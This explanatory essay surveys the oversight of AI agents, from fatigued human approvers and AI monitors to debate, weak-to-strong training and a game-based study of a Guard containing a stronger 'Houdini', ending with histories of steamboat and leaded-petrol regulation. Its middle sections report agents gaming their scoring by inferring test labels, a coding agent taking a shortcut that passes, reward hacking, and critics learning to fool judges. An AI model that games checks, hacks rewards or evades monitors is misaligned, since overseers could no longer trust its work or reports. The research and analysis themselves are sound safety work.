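A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

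Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer, without running anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the company with 50 harmful actions a year would let 43 through.

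Approval fatigue within a session explains only part of this, because even the early testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They did far worse than Mackworth's watchers, who had a duller task but knew exactly what to look for. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may have been used to clicking "approve" in their own work. They also had less reason to care than the programmer in the online shop, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't harm them. Anthropic had an interest in a poor human score, because it was making the case for an AI classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. People protecting their own database probably block more dangerous commands than the testers did, but they would have to block several times as many to reach even 50%.

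Many users have stopped reviewing permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan is short, arrives while the user is thinking about the task, and often contains something wrong or something the user would rather do another way. Many of the rejections may be matters of taste, so they don't show that people would spot a dangerous step in a plan, but they do show that the same users read carefully when their judgement regularly makes a difference.

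### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent act without approval, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. Bainbridge's account does not fully explain this pattern, because it implies that people interfere less as they grow used to an agent. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

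This interpretation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experience simply makes people passive. But interruptions measure activity, and we don't know how many harmful actions they prevented. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who dislike working with agents presumably give up long before their 750th session, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people.

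The change of strategy suits slow problems better than sudden ones. A user who no longer approves each command has given up the only human check that could save the shop's database in time. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can run it and compare the results before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

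Inside Anthropic, supervision seems to be taking up more of people's work. Wilmers and colleagues call the monitoring and tool-building that agents require "meta-work". The Korean summary puts its share at 22%, up from 10%, but doesn't specify what the percentages are a share of. It also reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure as 80% of delays, but in either version agents waited for people far more than people waited for agents.

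Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees in this the same lesson that safety researchers drew in the 1980s, that automation changes people's work instead of reducing it. The new work also divides their attention. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who approves every action of one agent can at least follow what it is doing, but someone managing three has to keep reconstructing what each did while she was looking at the others.

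### Can better design keep supervisors alert?

Mitchell and colleagues make the most pessimistic case, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, and the agents learn to write confident, skimmable plans that users approve even faster. This could happen without anyone intending it, but they do not show that it has happened.

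Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise over the course of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and cite users who report that their concentration fails. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but the user reports are weaker evidence, since people who find supervision easy have less reason to write about it. Experienced Claude Code users did adapt, although nobody has measured whether they now catch more problems.

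In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) focus less on the supervisor's mind and more on what she has to work with. Passi also co-wrote the other paper, so the two are not independent. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. In their view, companies have mostly added ways to intervene and neglected the knowledge and visibility that would tell users when to do so. They cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read the record.

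Researchers observed scientists in a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents. One task was to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent would have passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

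In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground at each moment of its walk. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. He could check this at a glance without reading the agent's log. This is a good example of what a skilled supervisor does when she stops approving every step, and it depends on knowing how flies walk. But if the agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label would shift by one video frame and the plot would still look right.

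Passi and Singh want agent builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to show the few signs of failure that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. Organisations that use agents should secure access to the logs before anything goes wrong, and give supervisors training, time and the authority to halt a run.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a longer list of measures, which deal with different weaknesses:

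- **Anchoring:** reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- **Too many requests:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as one batch, and asks separately only about actions that need human judgement.
- **Tiredness:** supervisors take enforced breaks, change tasks and share long shifts.
- **Fading skill:** they regularly do the underlying work without AI.
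- **Poor incentives:** the person who approves the work is not the one who benefits from its approval.

Mackworth's results support the breaks, but breaks alone would do little for testers who missed most dangerous commands early in the session. Reviewing actions in batches looks more promising, because Claude Code users reject plans much more readily than single commands. It also fits what experienced users already do. The two papers and Anthropic are closer here than they first appear, since Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, and Mitchell and colleagues want to save approval for decisions that need it. But people review a batch after the agent has acted, so batch review cannot protect the live database. For irreversible actions, the company still needs a check beforehand or, better, an agent without the password.

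The most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this to baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. If the company with 50,000 actions a year planted 100 harmless imitations of dangerous commands and its reviewers caught 60, it could estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. It would then know whether to expect closer to 5 or to 25 harmful actions to slip through. Reviewers would also see faults more often, which should help them stay alert. However, the planted errors have to resemble real faults. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

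Such measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may prefer systems without them. A company that skips them can still name a person as the supervisor. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

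## Can AI systems help people oversee stronger AI systems?

A company can plant errors to measure how much its reviewers miss, but this doesn't help the reviewers with work that is too hard or too long for them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully check themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. These methods rely on checking often being easier than doing. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in two minutes, and an assistant who points to a row with two sevens makes the check even faster.

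The main ideas are several years old. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Cotra suggested in 2021 testing whether non-experts with an AI assistant can match experts, and Bowman and colleagues took up that test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues asked whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's imperfect labels, just as future systems may have to learn from people weaker than they are.

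### Checking one step instead of a million

In theory, debate can let a judge check an AI system's work with very little effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a form of debate they call cross-examination. One AI system, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. Another, Bob, either accepts the result or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can win by pointing to a mistake if Alice made one, but if she made none, any step he picks will be correct and he will lose.

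Suppose the calculation consists of s simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. The judge then has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits Bob needs to identify the operation to look at, and the other three bits are that operation's inputs and output. For a calculation of about a million operations, the total is 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more. If all oversight worked like this, a reviewer's limited reading speed would hardly matter.

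However, the judge must have a fixed rule for checking each step, and Bob must be able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater could produce a long, plausible argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and two co-authors proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that much of the theory concerns the hardest possible cases of very hard problems, which even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve, and recommends instead studying what AI systems can learn to do.

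### Does debate help real judges?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

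Debate therefore helped, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistical test of that gain gave a p-value of 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may also be due to chance. AI judges' performance matters because a company that trains models through debate needs far more verdicts than people could supply.

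Results from earlier experiments were just as mixed. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Much of the advantage disappeared when the judge could see everything, which suggests that the debaters had helped mainly by supplying evidence and less by exposing bad reasoning.

The results for single advisers may matter more in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge with a single adviser. The programmer in the online shop, for example, hears only her coding agent's explanation of why a command is safe. The experiments exaggerate her problem, because they made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

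### One good critic may be enough

A full debate may also be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of strong and weak models. The strong model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three pairings, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer than the solver's defence alone did. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

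In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less when a critic was involved, and mostly summarised what it had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the failure resembles automation bias in people. An assistant can make its supervisor's judgments worse if she relies on its opinion instead of checking the work herself.

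Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models are better critics, but their answers are also harder to criticise. Whether this kind of oversight keeps up with stronger models depends on which ability grows faster.

Critics can also help during training, where developers increasingly use an AI judge to score a model's answers. The model learns whatever earns a high score, including how to fool the judge. Fooling the judge this way is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct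 answers fell. When they added a critic that earned points if the judge rejected an answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

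But the critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words. They think players will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The drawback of the cap is that some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

### Can a strong model learn from a weak teacher?

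Burns and colleagues' approach uses a weaker model as the teacher. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 70% with the teacher's labels but would score 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean that the teacher's mistakes had not lowered the student's score.

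In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The test task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels (a PGR of 0.23). The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but a second one failed on coding.

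This automated research was impressive, but it is weaker evidence about oversight than the 0.97 suggests. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, such as working out the correct labels of some test questions from the scores they got back. They could improve so quickly only because they received scores based on the correct answers, which a person supervising a superhuman system would not have. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports similar work on ten kinds of misbehaviour and acknowledges the same limit, that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to score.

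*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that training helped more when the teacher and student models were close in size. This suggests increasing model strength in small steps, with each model supervising one slightly stronger than itself.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how well such a chain might do. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, who tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

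p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

The researchers gave every model two ratings in each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model plays perfectly, as people do at noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed all three stages. They then fitted curves of this shape to four games that resemble oversight.

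| Game | The Guard's task | As models became more capable | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters hardly did | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | Guards were ahead, but Houdinis improved faster | 10.0% |
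| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in general ability. If equally capable models were equally matched and skill in the game rose one for one with general ability, the Guard would win 9% of the time at this gap. The results for Wargames and Backdoor Code are barely better than that. Debate's 51.7% is close to worthless as oversight, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

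These figures already assume the best possible chain. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. In an even game, two steps of 200 points have a 24% chance each, or 6% together, which is worse than a single step of 400. If a Guard instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, a single step up to a Houdini 400 points more capable would succeed half the time. Splitting that gap into two equal steps would give each a 76% chance, or 58% together, while using three would lower the total to 56%. Chains therefore help only when the game already favours the overseer.

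A developer would also have to oversee each new generation of models successfully. With a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding every time would fall below half after seven generations.

The exact percentages aren't very reliable. Engels and colleagues tested models spanning fewer than 300 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The models are also far weaker than today's, and they deceived only because the researchers had told them to. The more lasting result is that the overseer's chances depend heavily on the rules of the game, some of which a company can choose. For example, the shop's agent doesn't have the database password, which strongly favours its supervisor.

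### Mathematics has a cheap check

Mathematics comes close to the ideal that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. OpenAI therefore reported solutions or progress on fewer than one in ten. Such a low success rate does little harm where checking is easy, because people can discard the failures.

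About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers can check those proofs without trusting the model or following its argument. They need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, then run the checker, which applies the same rules to every line.

That leaves about 400 manuscripts that mathematicians have to read themselves. OpenAI withdrew three the day after posting them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker rejects. Even without a checker, mathematicians can agree that a sign is wrong once somebody points it out.

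### Work without a cheap check

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic, because they could count the judge's mistakes in those fields. The choice was sensible, but it means that much of the evidence for scalable oversight comes from tasks that need it least, because their answers are easier to check. Elasky and colleagues say that success in fields where this is harder is still a hypothesis.

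Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is deciding from many tests whether the next AI model is safe to release. Nobody can settle this by releasing the model into dangerous situations to see what it does. The researchers expect AI systems to produce convincing safety assessments with errors nobody notices, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

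AI systems' errors may be harder to find than human ones for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a research agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, some of their arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

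Human researchers make undetected errors too, and science has advanced anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but reply that scientists could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm, whereas a wrong safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anybody corrects it. The reply is convincing for rare and disastrous failures, but weaker for everyday misbehaviour, which users notice and developers can fix in the next version.

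Irving, who helped invent debate, also co-wrote this paper. It treats scalable oversight as one of the two leading ways to train AI systems for such work, but warns that debate has no good method for combining pieces of evidence that may share an error.

Scientific peer review shows how much AI can currently help with work that is partly checkable. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Claude agents reviewed 72 statistical projects that people had also reviewed. The agents caught coding errors and invalid methods that the human reviewers often overlooked, but did worse at interpreting results and suggesting better models. The agents and the people found few of the same problems, which is a good reason to use both.

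A person who receives an AI's critique still has to decide whether it is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist wrote of a critique, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." A supervisor who accepts critiques on this basis is judging how plausible they sound.

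### AI monitors at AI companies

AI companies already use AI systems to watch their own agents. OpenAI's monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines the actions and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor has reviewed tens of millions of interactions.

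The second report calls the monitoring "real-time", but IT Brief UK writes that the review happens after a session ends. IT Brief UK's description is more specific, which suggests it is right. If so, the monitor is a form of audit and could not have saved the shop's database.

Oversight depends heavily on the reasoning that models write down before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A harmful command can look routine, but the reasoning behind it may show that it is harmful. OpenAI says that this reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but may not stay that way. It uses this monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

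A monitor can greatly improve the human reviewer's job. Suppose the company whose agents perform 50,000 actions a year, 50 of them harmful, uses a monitor that catches 89% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 544 actions a year, and roughly one in 12 of those would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 without the monitor. A person could review two or three cases each working day, spend several minutes on each, and find real problems often enough to stay alert. Five or six harmful actions a year would still get past the monitor and go unseen by any person.

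### Shared blind spots, and problems nobody stops

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If it also misses 11% of them, but its errors are independent of the first one's, the two together would miss about 1.2%, or less than one harmful action a year. If both run on the same model and misread the same commands, the company still misses five or six a year. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be correlated, because AI systems often share weights, training methods and data. The monitor may also share these with the agent it watches, which would make it most likely to approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

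Companies can reduce this risk by using models from different developers, or by adding simple rules such as a ban on deleting anything in the live database. Carro and colleagues' experiments give some support for mixing models. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and in mixed panels this pattern reversed. But none of the panel arrangements significantly improved the judges' accuracy, so using a mix of monitors is a sensible precaution with little evidence behind it so far.

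A warning also has to change what somebody does. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's assessments, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They seldom revised their own ratings, even when the AI was right, though some of those ratings may not have needed revision.

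To prevent a loss, the company can let the monitor itself block actions, as Anthropic's classifier does. At the 1% false-alarm rate assumed above, this would wrongly interrupt the company's agents about 500 times a year. Somebody with authority then has to keep the monitor on when colleagues complain that it is slowing them down.

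## How long did institutions take to control earlier dangerous technologies?

Managers can keep a monitor running when their staff complain about it, but if the managers themselves prefer speed, someone outside the company has to act. Institutional oversight is the control of a technology through laws, regulators, standards bodies, insurers, courts and a company's own rules. People who doubt that it will keep up with AI often cite earlier technologies that killed thousands before anyone controlled them. We can use dates to check how long control took.

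Each case needs four of them:

1. The technology comes into wide use.
2. Someone with relevant knowledge and some evidence gives a credible warning to people who could act on it.
3. An institution makes the first rule meant to reduce the harm.
4. An institution makes the first rule that demonstrably reduces it. This means that somebody measured a fall in the harm, or in people's exposure to its cause, that other changes do not easily explain.

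Regulatory lag is the time between a credible warning and the first effective rule. Ineffective rules often come much earlier, so measuring only to the first rule of any kind can make the lag look much shorter. The reason for the delay also matters. An institution may have known too little, lacked the power to act, or had enough knowledge and power but chosen not to act.

### Steamboat boilers in the United States

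The first commercially successful American steamboat entered service in 1807. Ten years later, Philadelphia's city council conducted the first investigation of a steamboat explosion, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. The council sent its experts' proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that Alabama became the first state to require inspections, in 1826, and that several others followed. These laws had almost no effect because a state could regulate only travel within its borders.

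In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the institute's team worked between 1831 and 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, though some people had thought the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. Finally, it showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

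Boilers usually exploded because the water in them ran low. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the boat's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, besides serializing it in its own journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, with the causes still in dispute, the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

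Between April and June 1838, three steamboat disasters killed more than 300 people. In July, the U.S. Congress finally passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required a boiler inspection every six months. The owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars. The inspector certified his opinion of whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the law set no test. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody could face up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter.

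Inspectors lived on owners' fees, so they had little reason to fail a boiler. Langlois and colleagues write that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a careful visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test. Criminal penalties did not make up for the weak inspections. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that at least 70 marine explosions killed more than 600 people from 1841 to 1848. Prosecutors brought only 18 manslaughter cases in ten years and won nine, most of which ended in fines.

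In 1852 Congress required steamboat inspectors to test boilers under pressure instead of relying on their own opinion. Once a year, they had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The government now paid the inspectors, who could also license engineers and pilots. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that a crew in a hurry could not tie it down. Shipowners on the western rivers supported many of these changes, partly because they would no longer have to pay for inspections.

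Langlois and colleagues compared explosions on the western rivers with the number of miles passengers and crew travelled. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 law and a clear effect of the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged 63% less than the earlier trend predicted. Shortly before 1852, boatmen had begun to use a pump that worked while the boat was stopped, so the pump may explain some of the decline attributed to the law. But the economists found no similar break in the trend when they tested for one in 1848 or 1850.

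The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the unregulated system had failed, and that public anger and the engineers' evidence had weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues replied that travel had been getting safer all along. Explosions per mile fell by almost four fifths between 1825–29 and 1848–52, before the stronger law of 1852. But the same figures imply that people travelled 19 times as many miles, so deaths from explosions rose from about 90 in the earlier five years to about 900 in the later five. After the 1852 law, deaths on these rivers fell from about 180 a year to about 70, although traffic kept growing.

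Death counts from this period are rough. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, gives more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law, while Voulgaris gives the same number for 1847 to 1852. The longer period fits better with Langlois and colleagues' figures, which imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

An effective law came in 1852, 35 years after the Philadelphia inquiry and 16 years after the Franklin Institute finished its experiments. Congress did not pass a law that also covered freight boats and tugs until 1871, 54 years after the inquiry. The 1852 law put no one in charge of its nine regional inspectors, and it did not prevent the worst disaster. In 1865 the captain of the *Sultana* was in too much of a hurry to have a boiler properly repaired, and the boat exploded while carrying more than 2,400 people. Her legal capacity was 376, and as many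 as 1,800 people died.

Until 1836, governments lacked the knowledge to regulate boilers. The states also lacked the power, and in 1832 a Senate committee doubted that it was Congress's place to choose between kinds of engine. After 1838, nobody could seriously claim that Congress lacked the power to regulate boilers, and the federal Treasury had already paid for the research, so the main obstacle for the next 14 years was a lack of will in Congress.

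*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) used boilers as a precedent for computers, which were taking control of dangerous machinery. Builders had used high-pressure steam before anyone understood why boilers failed. The comparison fits the early years well but 1852 less well, because software has no obvious equivalent of filling a boiler with water to see whether it holds.

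### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted a more powerful engine but had to stop it "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead solved the problem. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but not whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm the public.

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) dates the first warning about leaded petrol to 1922, when chemistry professor Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets, a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the risk. Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

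In October 1924, five workers making a lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another, and 35 more showed severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had already died at two other plants. Workers called one of those plants "the house of butterflies" because so many people there hallucinated insects. New York State banned sales of leaded petrol. The federal Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts.

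The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that manufacturers could control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control them across the whole country. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Other speakers said that the benefits were certain and that nobody had shown any harm to the public after 27 months of sales.

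Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and asked the government to keep studying the question, which the government did not do. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, and Ethyl quickly agreed.

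For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on the additive. Their main scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled it with others at the same plant, whom he treated as unexposed. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and harmless. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and drew the same conclusion. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had studied lead in ancient ice and in mummies, showed that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe had mistaken worldwide pollution for a natural level of lead.

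Needleman was a participant in this history. He published an influential study of lead and children's intelligence in 1979, and the industry attacked him for it. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, also writes that industry ignored the early warnings and funded scientists willing to support it. Kovarik contributed to Needleman and Gee's chapter, so the two accounts are not independent. Still, the gap in public research is documented. Outsiders are better placed with AI because they can test a released model themselves, but they still depend on companies for information about what happens before release.

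The US began to remove lead from gasoline partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which General Motors planned to fit to its cars to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead, and it ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. The industry advertised that this would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. A court threw out the rule, but an appeals court restored it in 1976.

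The results were quick. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Petrol cannot explain the whole of the long decline in blood lead, because lead was also disappearing from food cans and new house paint. But between 1975 and 1984, lead in the air fell almost as much as lead in petrol, by 71% compared with 73%.

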